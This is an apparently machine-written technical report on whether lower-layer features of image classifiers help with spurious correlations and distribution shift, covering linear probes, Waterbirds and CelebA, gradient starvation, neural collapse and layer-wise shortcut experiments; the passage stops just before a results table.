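# Do lower-layer features that higher layers discard make neural networks more robust to distribution shift and spurious correlations?

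## What the layers of a network hold, and what it means to discard a feature

An image classifier assigns a label to a picture. Most current ones are deep neural networks, which apply a sequence of operations called layers, each to the output of the one before. Training adjusts the numbers inside these layers (the weights) until the network's labels match those people gave to a large set of example pictures. For a given picture, each layer outputs a vector of numbers, called its activations or its representation of the picture. The last step is a linear classifier, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the numbers in one representation and predicts the class with the highest score.

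That classifier normally takes input only from the penultimate layer, the one directly beneath it, so earlier layers can affect the prediction only through that layer's output vector. Accuracy often falls when the test pictures differ from the training pictures, for instance when the usual backgrounds change, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the upper layers have discarded features that would still have predicted the label, so a classifier attached to a lower layer should be more robust. Others think those features are still present in the penultimate layer but the final classifier combines them badly.

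Many papers call the penultimate layer's output the "last-layer representation" because they count the classifier separately. An "intermediate" or "earlier" layer is any layer before the penultimate one, including the layer immediately before it, which may be far from the input.

### How a ResNet and a vision transformer build representations

He, Zhang and colleagues introduced the ResNet (residual network) in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) after observing that, past a certain depth, adding layers to an ordinary network raised its error even on the training data. A ResNet has a shortcut around every few layers that adds their input to their output. If $x$ is the input to a block of two or three layers and $F(x)$ is what those layers compute, the block outputs $y = F(x) + x$. The layers therefore only have to learn a correction to their input, and if no correction is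 useful, training can push $F$ towards zero.

The common 50-layer version has 16 such blocks in four stages. The layers are convolutions, which slide small filters over the picture and record how strongly each filter responds at each position. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels enters the first stage as a grid of 56 by 56 positions. The later stages shrink the grid to 28, 14 and then 7 positions a side, while the count of numbers stored at each position grows from 256 to 2,048. The network then averages over the 49 remaining positions and passes the resulting 2,048 numbers to the classifier. The first stage outputs about 803,000 numbers per picture (56 × 56 × 256), nearly 400 times as many as the classifier receives.

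Residual connections make it easy to carry a feature upwards, but they don't guarantee that it reaches the top. He and colleagues write that in a ResNet "all information is always passed through", which is true of the identity shortcut by itself. However, $F(x)$ can cancel part of $x$ in the sum, and the block sets negative values to zero after the addition. Where the sizes change between stages, the shortcut also skips positions and either pads the vector with zeros or passes it through a learned projection.

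The vision transformer (ViT) of Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, starts by cutting the picture into square patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224-pixel picture gives 196 of them. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers in the smallest standard model), to which the network adds a code for the patch's position. One extra vector, the class token, joins the sequence. Then come 12, 24 or 32 identical blocks, depending on the model's size. In each block a self-attention step lets every vector take in a weighted mixture of the others, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. Both steps add their result to their input, as in a ResNet:

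$$z' = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')) + z'$$

MSA is the attention step, MLP is the small network, and LN is a rescaling. The vectors keep the same length throughout, so the shortcuts never need a projection. The classifier uses only the class token. The 196 patch vectors still hold information about the picture after the last block, but it affects the prediction only if attention has already copied it into the class token.

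Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared the size of the vector carried by each shortcut connection with the size of what the block adds to it. This ratio was much larger in a ViT than in a ResNet. In the first half of the ViT, the class token passed mostly along the shortcuts while the blocks rewrote the patch vectors, and in the second half this reversed. They also measured how similarly pairs of layers represent the same images. Low and high layers of a ViT were much alike, whereas the layers of a ResNet fell into distinct stages. When they trained ViTs without the shortcuts in one block, the layers before and after that block stopped resembling each other, and accuracy fell by 4% when the block was in the middle.

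A ViT may therefore have less to gain from its lower layers than a ResNet, since its upper layers resemble them more, but this is only a guess. The similarity score reduces two representations to one number, a limit that Raghu and colleagues acknowledge, so two layers could score as highly similar even if one lacked the feature that a shifted test depends on.

### Reading a layer with a linear probe

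To ask about a particular feature, researchers use linear probes, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed as a kind of thermometer for networks. Freeze the trained network, take the representation $h_k$ at layer $k$, and train a new linear classifier on it:

$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

Softmax turns the weighted sums into probabilities. Training the probe adjusts only $W$ and $b$, so the network itself doesn't change. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes), probes misclassified 94% of validation images after the first block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. The improvement with depth was almost perfectly steady.

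Probe accuracy can rise with depth even though no layer can add information about the picture. The data processing inequality states that if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $Z$ contains at most as much information about $X$ as $Y$ does. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person in the savannah could act only on the photograph. Similarly, layers lose information as depth increases but put what remains into a form that a linear classifier can use, so a probe score reflects both effects.

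The steady improvement held for ImageNet classes on images like those in ImageNet. Researchers disagree about whether it also holds when the data changes.

Comparisons between layers also depend on how one builds the probe. The lower layers of a ResNet have huge grids with few numbers per position, and Alain and Bengio averaged over the grid to keep the probe manageable, which loses information before the probe is applied. Raghu and colleagues tried to compensate by keeping several regions of the grid separate and found very little difference. They also found that, in large ViTs, probes on middle layers did up to 30 percentage points better if the network had first trained on JFT-300M, Google's in-house collection of some 300 million images, than if it had trained only on ImageNet.

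### Core features, spurious features and the worst group

A cow classifier can do well by detecting grass, then fail on a cow standing on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) uses this example to illustrate a shortcut, a rule that works on test data from the training distribution but fails on data from a different one. Grass is a spurious feature here, while the cow's shape is a core feature, meaning one that predicts the label in both distributions.

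Two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, recur throughout this literature. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, so the bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. In the validation and test sets, each kind appears equally often on land and on water. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and the task is to say whether the person is blond. Sex is the spurious feature, since 94% of the blond pictures show women (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*).

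Each combination of label and spurious feature makes a group:

| Dataset | Group | Share of training images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (4,795 images) | landbird on land | 73% (3,498) |
| | landbird on water | 4% (184) |
| | waterbird on land | 1% (56) |
| | waterbird on water | 22% (1,057) |
| CelebA (162,770 images) | woman, not blond | 44% |
| | woman, blond | 14% |
| | man, not blond | 41% |
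| | man, blond | 1% (1,387) |

A Waterbirds classifier that looks only at the background is right on 4,555 of 4,795 images, or 95%, when the data has the training proportions, but it gets every waterbird on land wrong. Because this failure barely lowers average accuracy, researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the model handles worst. The average stays high even on the balanced test set, because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, and later papers do the same.

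A pretrained ResNet-50, trained in the ordinary way to minimise average error over all examples, reached 97.3% average and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. The same models classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group, so they had fitted the 56 Waterbirds training images of waterbirds on land backgrounds without learning a rule that carried over to new ones.

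The shortcut works differently in the two datasets. Background alone nearly solves Waterbirds. Sex alone can't solve CelebA, because three quarters of the women aren't blond either, but a model can learn that men are almost never blond and so require stronger evidence from a man's hair before labeling him blond. Worst-group accuracies also need care when compared between papers. For ordinary training of a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues report 68.8%, and Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, report 74.9%. Including the 60.0% above, the results for ordinary training differ by almost 15 points.

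### Two things that papers call "out-of-distribution"

Shifts within a task keep the same labels at test time. In Waterbirds, only the proportions of the groups change. Other tests add noise to the pictures or replace photographs with images in another style, as in ImageNet-R.

Other papers use "out-of-distribution" to mean transfer to another dataset. They take a network trained on one dataset and train a new probe on a second, often with entirely different classes, to find which layer works best for the new task. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, study shifts within individual datasets and explicitly distinguish their work from earlier tests on new datasets and new classes.

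A bird's shape predicts the Waterbirds label in training, so training somewhat favors keeping that feature, though the network might still discard it. The same training does not favor keeping features that only other tasks need, such as those that distinguish one kind of handwriting from another. It would therefore be unsurprising if upper layers had lost features that a new set of classes needs, and that loss would be weak evidence that they had also lost features the original task needs after a shift.

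### Three meanings of "discarded"

"Discarded" covers three situations, which we can distinguish using a toy version of Waterbirds. Let $b$ be $+1$ for a water background and $-1$ for land, and let $s$ be $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird.

Suppose first that the penultimate representation contains only $b$. A waterbird on land and a landbird on land then have the same representation, so no classifier of any kind that takes it as input can tell them apart.

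Now suppose that it contains the pair $(b,\ b \times s)$. Multiplying the two numbers gives $s$, so the bird can be recovered, but not by a linear classifier, because no weighted sum of the two numbers gets all four groups right.

Finally, let the representation be the pair $(b,\ s)$ and let the trained classifier compute $3b + s$. A waterbird on land scores $-3 + 1 = -2$, so the classifier predicts "landbird". The bird is readable from the representation, but the classifier gives it too little weight. Setting the weights to $0$ and $1$ classifies every group correctly without changing any earlier layer.

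Three tests distinguish these cases. A non-linear probe (a small network trained on the frozen representation) can show that information is present, whatever its form. A linear probe shows that the information is present in a usable form. The third test retrains the network's final classifier on data where the spurious correlation is broken and compares it with the original. This retrained classifier is itself a linear probe on the penultimate layer. The table shows how each one performs on the worst group.

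| What has happened to the core feature | Non-linear probe | Linear probe or retrained classifier | Original classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| gone from the representation | fails | fails | fails |
| present, but not linearly readable | succeeds | fails | fails |
| readable, but with little weight | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

A probe's success is good evidence that the layer holds the information, but its failure may only mean that the probe was too small or had too few training examples. The choice of training data matters as much. A probe fitted to the ordinary Waterbirds training set meets the same 95% correlation as the network did and may learn the same shortcut, in which case its failure isn't evidence about the layer. Izmailov and colleagues avoid this by fitting the classifier on held-out images with equal numbers from each group. But the smallest validation group has 133 images,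 which leaves 532 balanced images to fit 2,048 weights, so the probe can still fail for lack of data.

A higher layer can be said to have discarded a feature only if a lower layer passes the test that the higher layer fails. If no layer passes, the network never made the feature usable, and reading lower layers won't help. If a linear probe does better on the lower layer, something went wrong in between, but the result doesn't establish whether the information was lost or only became harder to read. Uselis and Oh call such probe scores "information content". The scores don't measure information in the strict sense of the data processing inequality, though Uselis and Oh add non-linear probes as a check.

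This report examines their claim that representations from intermediate layers frequently generalise to shifted data substantially better than the representation from the penultimate layer. Kirichenko and colleagues make the opposing claim that ordinary training already puts the core features into the penultimate representation, well enough that retraining only the final classifier can match the best methods for robustness to spurious correlations. Both claims could hold on the same dataset, since a penultimate layer can keep enough to compete with other methods while a lower layer keeps more.

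## Why training may lead higher layers to drop features that a shifted test needs

### Information shrinks with depth, but usable information can grow

Because each layer of a feed-forward network computes its output only from the output of the layer below, the data processing inequality applies to every step up the network. If $R_l$ is the representation at layer $l$ and $S$ is any property of the picture, such as the bird's shape, then

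$$I(S; R_{l+1}) \le I(S; R_l)$$

The mutual information $I(S; R)$ is how much seeing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $S$ for an observer with unlimited computing power. The inequality applies only to complete layer outputs. A vision transformer's class token is only part of a layer's output, and it can hold more information about the bird in block 12 than in block 6 because attention keeps copying information into it from the patch vectors.

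The inequality alone proves little about robustness. Its two sides can be equal, so it holds even for a network that loses no information. It also ranks raw pixels at least as high as any layer, yet linear classifiers do badly on raw pixels.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on who is reading. Fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, for instance all linear classifiers. Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$ be the lowest average log loss that any member of the family can reach when it predicts the label $Y$ from $R$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ the lowest it can reach without seeing $R$. The usable information is the difference:

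$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, $\mathcal{V}$-information is ordinary mutual information. For a restricted family, computation can increase it, as when someone turns the hexadecimal code of Alain and Bengio's lion back into a photograph. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) interprets the increase more carefully, as a learned feature making existing information easier to use without creating new information.

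A linear probe can therefore do better or worse on a layer than on the one below it, and only measurement can settle which. Uselis and Oh also tested whether a more flexible probe would change the result. They fitted probes to CIFAR-10 images (small photographs in ten classes) with noise, blur and similar corruptions added. In a ResNet-18, a linear probe scored 70.3% on the penultimate layer and 75.7% two layers lower. Adding a hidden layer of 512 units to the probe raised the penultimate score only to 71.0%. So the penultimate layer's lower score doesn't seem to come from storing the same features in a non-linear form, unless that form was too complicated for a probe of that size.

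### Cross-entropy and gradient starvation

Image classifiers usually learn by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. For two classes, with label $y = \pm 1$ and network output $f$, the loss on one picture is $\log(1 + e^{-yf})$. Each picture contributes to the gradient (which determines how the weights change to lower the loss) in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the network currently gives the correct label. The loss depends only on how well the network separates the training labels, so keeping two pictures of the same class distinct does not lower it, and a second feature lowers it very little once one feature already separates the classes.

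Suppose that every picture has a colour and a shape, and that each of them points to one of the two labels. In training, colour agrees with the label 95% of the time and shape 90%, independently given the label, so whether colour is right on a picture says nothing about whether shape is. At the start the network gives each label a probability of 0.5, and every picture contributes with strength 0.5. Now let the network learn colour alone, until it gives 95% to whichever label the colour indicates. The average strength is then

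$$0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$$

The gradient that trains the network to use shape has therefore dropped to 19% of its initial size, although shape is as informative as before. Half of the remaining gradient comes from the one picture in twenty in which colour is misleading.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for effects of this kind. Its setting was a class in which every example carries one feature and only a fraction carry a second, and the network learned the rarer feature more slowly. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a definition in terms of the trained network. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

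$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d (s_i^2)} < 0$$

which means that strengthening $i$ leaves the network responding less to $j$. They prove that this happens under cross-entropy when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly in the training examples.

The proof assumes an extremely wide network whose output is nearly a linear function of its weights and whose internal features hardly change from their random starting point during training. It therefore explains why the output may make little use of a feature, but it can't show that an upper layer loses one.

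### Simplicity bias

Starvation makes the feature a network learns first especially important, and networks tend to learn simple features first. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that feature. In one of their datasets, each picture is a handwritten digit (0 or 1) stacked on a photograph (car or truck), and in training either half is enough to predict the label. To see which half a trained network used, they shuffled one half across pictures, which removed its relationship to the label. Shuffling the digits reduced the accuracy of four standard architectures to chance, while shuffling the photographs left their outputs essentially unchanged, even though one of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained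 on the photographs alone.

The preference can also lower accuracy without any shift. In a synthetic dataset, one feature with a straight boundary could predict 95% of labels, and several more complex features could each predict all of them. Small networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data. When that feature was removed, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%.

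These experiments measure the network's output, so they don't show whether the ignored feature was missing from the penultimate layer or merely unused. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, get closer to an answer with a theorem about data where the features are independent given the label, as colour and shape are above. One feature separates the classes perfectly with a straight boundary, and at least one other separates them perfectly with a more complicated one. Under some technical conditions, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer ends training with hidden units that respond only to the straight-boundary feature, so its penultimate representation has lost the others in the strict sense. A linear probe lower down wouldn't recover them, because only the raw input lies below the hidden layer, and they aren't linearly readable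 there. Lower layers can help only if one of them makes the feature readable before a later layer drops it, and Morwani and colleagues say that theory doesn't yet give a clear picture of how deeper networks train.

Networks can favour a feature because it is easy to extract, as well as because its boundary is simple. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this ease of extraction availability and distinguish it from predictivity, which is how often the feature indicates the right label. They drew pictures with a circle and a square, each coloured according to one feature, and varied the shapes' sizes. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was the less reliable guide to the label. In experiments with artificial vectors, this bias grew with the number of layers and was almost absent in linear models.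 This gives some reason to expect a linear probe to weigh features by their predictivity, provided the layers beneath it haven't already suppressed one of them.

The bias is not always a defect. Pezeshki and colleagues note that starvation can protect a network from overfitting when the dominant feature still works at test time. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, trace the bias to ReLU, the usual function that sets negative values to zero inside a network. They searched for better replacements, which improved results very little on four standard image datasets. But when a dataset contained shortcuts, different replacements steered the network towards different image features.

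### Neural collapse

The pressures above act on which features a network picks up. Neural collapse concerns what happens to the penultimate representation late in training, after the network already labels every training picture correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, used the term for four tendencies that appear together as training continues:

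1. The representations of all training pictures in a class converge to the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart in angle, as widely spread as geometry allows.
3. The classifier's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
4. The classifier ends up choosing whichever class mean is nearest.

Papyan, Han and Donoho observed neural collapse, in which the last-layer features of each class converge to their class mean, with three architectures on seven datasets. For each of the 21 combinations, they picked the trained model with the lowest test error. With two classes, the means become two opposite points. A fully collapsed Waterbirds network would send every waterbird in the training set to one point and every landbird to the other, so its last-layer features would keep the label but lose the background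 and the details of the bird.

However, full collapse is a limit that training may only approach. If the differences within a class shrink a thousandfold but keep their pattern, a probe with large enough weights can still recover them, although a weight penalty or a small probe-training set will make this harder. Collapse is also defined on training pictures, and a shifted test uses new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse in the same way on test pictures.

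Researchers also disagree about whether collapse is harmful. Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy on test data and resistance to adversarial changes (tiny alterations chosen to fool the network) improved as collapse progressed. *Limitations of Neural Collapse* describes several settings in which stronger collapse on training data accompanied worse results on ordinary test data and on transfer to other datasets. Uselis and Oh measured how tightly each class clusters at each layer of a ResNet-18 on corrupted CIFAR images, and found the tightest clusters at the penultimate layer. Accuracy on shifted data is weaker there, which fits the idea that collapse hurts under shift but isn't evidence of cause, because the penultimate layer is usually also the best one on unshifted data. The evidence for the tunnel effect, a related proposal that later layers compress what earlier ones have already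 separated, comes mainly from tests of transfer to other datasets.

### Why a feature can be present and still go unused

In the colour and shape example, colour might agree with the label only 50% of the time after the shift, while shape still agrees 90% of the time. If the penultimate layer keeps only colour, no probe on that layer can exceed 50% accuracy, whatever data the probe trains on, because colour no longer carries any information about the label.

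Let an earlier layer keep both. Because the two features are independent given the label, the best classifier adds up their log-odds. With $c$ and $s$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$ according to the label that colour and shape indicate, a probe trained on the original data computes

$$\log\frac{0.95}{0.05}\, c + \log\frac{0.90}{0.10}\, s = 2.94\,c + 2.20\,s$$

When colour and shape disagree, the probe follows colour by a margin of 0.75, so shape can lower the probe's confidence but never change its decision. A probe trained on shifted data gives colour a weight of $\log(0.5/0.5) = 0$ and follows shape.

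| Layer contains | Probe trained on | Weights (colour, shape) | Accuracy on original data | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour | original data | 2.94, none | 95% | 50% |
| colour | shifted data | 0, none | 50% | 50% |
| colour and shape | original data | 2.94, 2.20 | 95% | 50% |
| colour and shape | shifted data | 0, 2.20 | 90% | 90% |

A probe doesn't necessarily use every feature a layer contains. The probes trained on original data score identically on the two layers, and only the probe trained on shifted data shows that one layer has lost shape and the other hasn't.

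Measures of usable information have the same problem. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that estimating usable information assumes the same distribution for fitting the predictor and for testing it. By definition the quantity can't be negative, since a predictor can ignore its input. But the colour-only probe, fitted to the original data, has an average loss of 1.52 on the shifted data, compared with 0.69 for a predictor that always gives both labels equal odds, so the estimate is −0.83. For the layer with both features the estimate is −0.10, so shape reduces the loss even though it doesn't improve accuracy.

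Coloured MNIST, a benchmark built from handwritten digits, has almost this structure. The label depends on whether the digit is 5 or higher, but a quarter of the labels are flipped, so shape agrees with the label 75% of the time. Colour agrees 90% of the time in one training set, 80% in another and 10% in the test set. Even at 80%, colour is the stronger predictor, with log-odds of 1.39 against 1.10 for shape. A classifier that fitted the training distribution perfectly would therefore follow colour and score 10% on the test.

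With ordinary training, Pezeshki and colleagues got 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test. They then tried spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on the weights with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%, where shape allows at most 75%. The new network had still learned colour, since both networks scored 9.4% when they erased the digits and left only the colour. Spectral decoupling changed the balance between the features, and accuracy on the training data fell to 70.0%, so the method gives shape more influence than the training data justify. Pezeshki and colleagues also warn that the benchmark assumes access to the test environment for tuning, which applies to every method they compared. On CelebA, a variant with four tuned settings raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6%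 to 91.6%.

### Memorised minority examples

Uselis and Oh found that probes trained only on original data often do better under shift at an intermediate layer than at the penultimate one. The argument so far does not explain this, because it implies that such probes should gain nothing from a lower layer that holds colour and shape in the proportions above. For datasets like Waterbirds and CelebA, Uselis and Oh suggest that the penultimate features are too specialised to the training set, possibly because the network has memorised the minority examples in that set.

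Suppose shape's agreement with the label rises to 97%. Its log-odds weight is now 3.48, more than colour's 2.94, so a probe trained on original data at a layer with both features follows shape and scores 97% before and after the shift. Suppose also that the network has trained until it labels every training picture correctly. For the 5% of pictures with a misleading colour, it does this by detecting some accidental detail of each one and using it to flip the colour signal before the penultimate layer. The resulting signal agrees with the label on every training picture.

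A probe on the penultimate layer trains on the same pictures, for which the layer's colour signal always matches the label and shape is wrong 3% of the time. Any weight on shape would bring those 3% closer to the boundary, so as training continues the probe comes to rely almost entirely on the colour signal. New pictures lack the memorised details that made this signal match every training label, so their signal reflects only colour, and the probe scores 50% after the shift. The layer still contains shape, but the probe has little reason to use it, because memorisation has removed the training exceptions to the colour shortcut.

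In Waterbirds, networks given standard training fit nearly all of the 240 training images whose background contradicts the label. Neural collapse would have the same effect, by drawing those images to their class mean. At a lower layer, where the network hasn't yet corrected them, a probe that relies on the background still makes large errors on these images, and those errors push it towards using the bird. This explanation only works if the lower layer's core features together predict the label better than the shortcut does. With shape at 90%, as in the table, the lower probe would follow colour even without memorisation. Waterbirds plausibly meets the condition, since the bird determines the label by construction and the background agrees with it only 95% of the time.

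Uselis and Oh offer some indirect evidence. For each group, they divided the average squared distance between training and test images by the average squared distance among the training images, and used the ratio's difference from 1 as a sensitivity score. On CelebA, the minority groups scored highest at the penultimate layer and much lower at intermediate layers. We would expect this pattern if the network memorised the minority images it trained on, because it would place them apart from new ones. But the ratio also rises if the training images cluster more tightly, and it doesn't show which features a probe relies on.

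Memorising minority examples also can't explain all the gains. Corrupted CIFAR images have no minority group, yet probes trained on clean images still do slightly better on them when they use earlier layers. Uselis and Oh's broader hypothesis, that intermediate features change less when the input changes, is a more plausible explanation for these gains.

A direct test would remove the memorisation but keep the spurious correlation. One would hold back part of the training set, train the network on the rest, and fit two probes at every layer, one on pictures the network trained on and one on an equal number of held-back pictures with the same group proportions. If memorisation is the cause, the penultimate-layer probe fitted on held-back pictures should do much better than the one fitted on training pictures, and close most of the gap to the lower layers. If the gap stays, the penultimate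 layer itself holds the core feature in a less usable form. The usual Waterbirds validation set is unsuitable because bird and background are independent in it, so fitting the probes on it would remove the spurious correlation as well as the memorisation.

A check that takes less computation is to compare each probe's accuracy on minority pictures from the network's training set with its accuracy on new minority pictures. If the network has memorised its minority pictures, the difference should be large at the penultimate layer and small lower down. CelebA is better than Waterbirds for either experiment, because Waterbirds has too few training images of waterbirds on land to divide between network and probe, while CelebA's smallest group is about 25 times as large.

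## Experiments with planted shortcuts that track features through the layers

Experimenters who build their own images can set how often each feature agrees with the label. They can then train two networks that differ only in whether the training images contained a shortcut, so any difference between their layers is due to the shortcut.

### Two predictive features before and after training

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. They trained networks to classify one of these properties, froze them, and fitted linear probes for all three properties to the upper layers. They fitted the same probes to untrained networks with random weights to see what training had changed.

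One of the networks was AlexNet, an older design with five convolutional layers followed by two fully connected hidden layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. In the untrained network, probes on the output of the convolutional layers identified colour perfectly and shape and texture better than chance, but scores fell in the fully connected layers. Training on one property raised its score unless it was already perfect. Scores for the other two properties fell below their untrained levels but stayed above chance, and they also declined from one layer to the next.

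Part of the decline with depth is therefore not caused by training. Hermann and Lampinen narrowed the fully connected layers to 29 units for this task, and layers that narrow may be unable to pass on all the information they receive. They leave the effect of width to later work.

A property with no relation to the label isn't a core feature, so their next experiment is closer to our question. They made two properties agree on every training picture, as if every triangle were red, so that either one predicted the label perfectly. When AlexNet could use colour or shape, colour became almost perfectly readable, while shape became less readable than in an untrained network at two of the three probed layers. When it could use shape or texture, shape was more readable. ResNet-50 showed the same order. So training can make a perfectly predictive feature less readable than it was before training.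 But one of the two layers where shape became less readable was the lowest one they probed, so we don't know whether shape stayed readable in any layer below it.

They also trained a small network on strings of 32 bits. Sixteen bits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute, and the other sixteen carried a hard one, which needs several layers. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. Once the easy feature agreed with the label 80% of the time, the network relied on the easy feature, showing the simplicity bias described earlier. A linear probe on the last hidden layer could read the easy feature even when it was useless for predicting the label, but could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. Non-linear probes did little better, which suggests that the layer had lost the hard feature. Probes still recovered single input bits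 with about 80% accuracy, so the layer had mainly lost the combination of those bits.

### Core features that arrive late

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) got a more favourable result from a similar design in *Complexity Matters*. Their inputs are rows of $+1$s and $-1$s. The core feature is computed from one set of positions and determines the label in every example. The spurious feature is computed from another set and agrees with the label in a chosen share of examples. The remaining positions are noise. In one version, each feature is a parity, the product of all the values in its set. Knowing any nine values of a ten-position parity does not help predict the product, so longer parities are much harder to learn.

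In one set of experiments, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units received new examples throughout training, so it could not memorise them. Simpler spurious features delayed learning of the core feature more, but even one nearly as complex as the core feature slowed it noticeably. The strength of the correlation made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which the delay grew sharply. Even when the spurious feature agreed with the label 99% of the time, the network eventually computed the core function perfectly.

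Most hidden units specialised in either the core positions or the spurious ones. The spurious units kept their role after the network had learned the core feature, and a classifier refitted on balanced data could still recover the spurious feature from the hidden layer. Qiu and colleagues also found that the network learned both features at the same time when the functions were built up in steps, so that learning the simple terms helped with the complex ones. Some robustness methods can fail in such cases because they rely on the network learning the shortcut first and use its early mistakes to identify the minority examples.

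The hard feature survived here but not in Hermann and Lampinen's bit strings, and two differences could explain why. Here the core feature was always right and the network trained on unlimited examples, whereas in the bit strings it was right 90% of the time and the network trained on 256 examples. Waterbirds falls in between, since the bird always determines the label but there are fewer than 5,000 training images. Qiu and colleagues report that on datasets of limited size, the delay in learning the core feature led to worse final performance.

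A network can also represent a weak shortcut without generalizing worse. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a small convolutional network to name shapes whose horizontal position matched the shape in about 60% of training pictures. The penultimate layer represented position to some extent, yet on a test set without the correlation, this network did better than one trained without any shortcut. Like Qiu and colleagues, they examined only the top representation, so neither study shows at which depth a feature appears or disappears.

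### Training on clean and skewed data in parallel

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, designed an experiment for that purpose. They made two versions of each of three datasets. In the clean version the shortcut tells the network nothing about the label, and in the skewed version it nearly always matches the label:

- On CIFAR-10 the shortcut is a handwritten digit blended into the top left corner. In the clean version the digit is random, and in the skewed version it indicates the class.
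- On Waterbirds it is the background.
- On CelebA it is sex. They removed pictures until the four groups were balanced, then replaced blond men with blond women and non-blond women with non-blond men to create the skew.

Skewed images replaced either 15 of every 16 clean images or 127 of every 128. The second setting, at about 99.2% skewed, is considerably harsher than the usual 95% in Waterbirds.

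The experiments used VGG-11 (a plain convolutional network), ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-T (a more recent convolutional network) and DeiT-Ti (a small vision transformer), each divided into six blocks. Block 0 is the first convolution and block 5 is the final linear classifier, so only blocks 0 to 4 produce representations. All test images are clean. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on clean Waterbirds misclassified 2.1% of them, and one trained on the harsher skew misclassified 18.2%. The experiment divides this 16.1-point gap among the blocks.

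To do so, Tsoy and Konstantinov trained hybrid networks, whose lower and upper blocks learn from different data:

1. Start a clean network and a hybrid from the same weights.
2. Draw a batch of clean images and make the skewed version of the same batch.
3. Update the clean network on the clean batch and the hybrid on the skewed batch.
4. Overwrite the hybrid's lower blocks with those of the clean network, and return to step 2.

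The finished hybrid's lower blocks have learned only from clean data, while its upper blocks have learned from skewed data. Training both networks at once matters because upper layers normally adapt to lower layers that are still changing, which wouldn't happen if the upper blocks were refitted at the end on finished features. Parallel training also keeps the image order and optimiser settings the same.

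If clean lower blocks remove much of the extra error, the shortcut must have depended on what skewed data did to those blocks. Tsoy and Konstantinov call the amount removed spurious feature encoding. They then build the opposite hybrid, with lower blocks from the skewed network and upper blocks trained on clean data. If its error stays high, the lower blocks no longer supply what the upper ones need, and they call this core feature forgetting:

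$$\text{encoding} = \mathrm{er}(\text{skewed}) - \mathrm{er}(\text{clean below, skewed above})$$

$$\text{forgetting} = \mathrm{er}(\text{skewed below, clean above}) - \mathrm{er}(\text{clean})$$

Here $\mathrm{er}$ is the error on clean test images. Dividing by the total gap turns both quantities into percentages. Moving the boundary up one block at a time shows how much each block adds.

### Where the shortcut enters and where the core feature is lost

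The table gives these percentages for the pretrained ResNet-18 under the harsher skew. Small negative values mean that including the block slightly reduced the measure.

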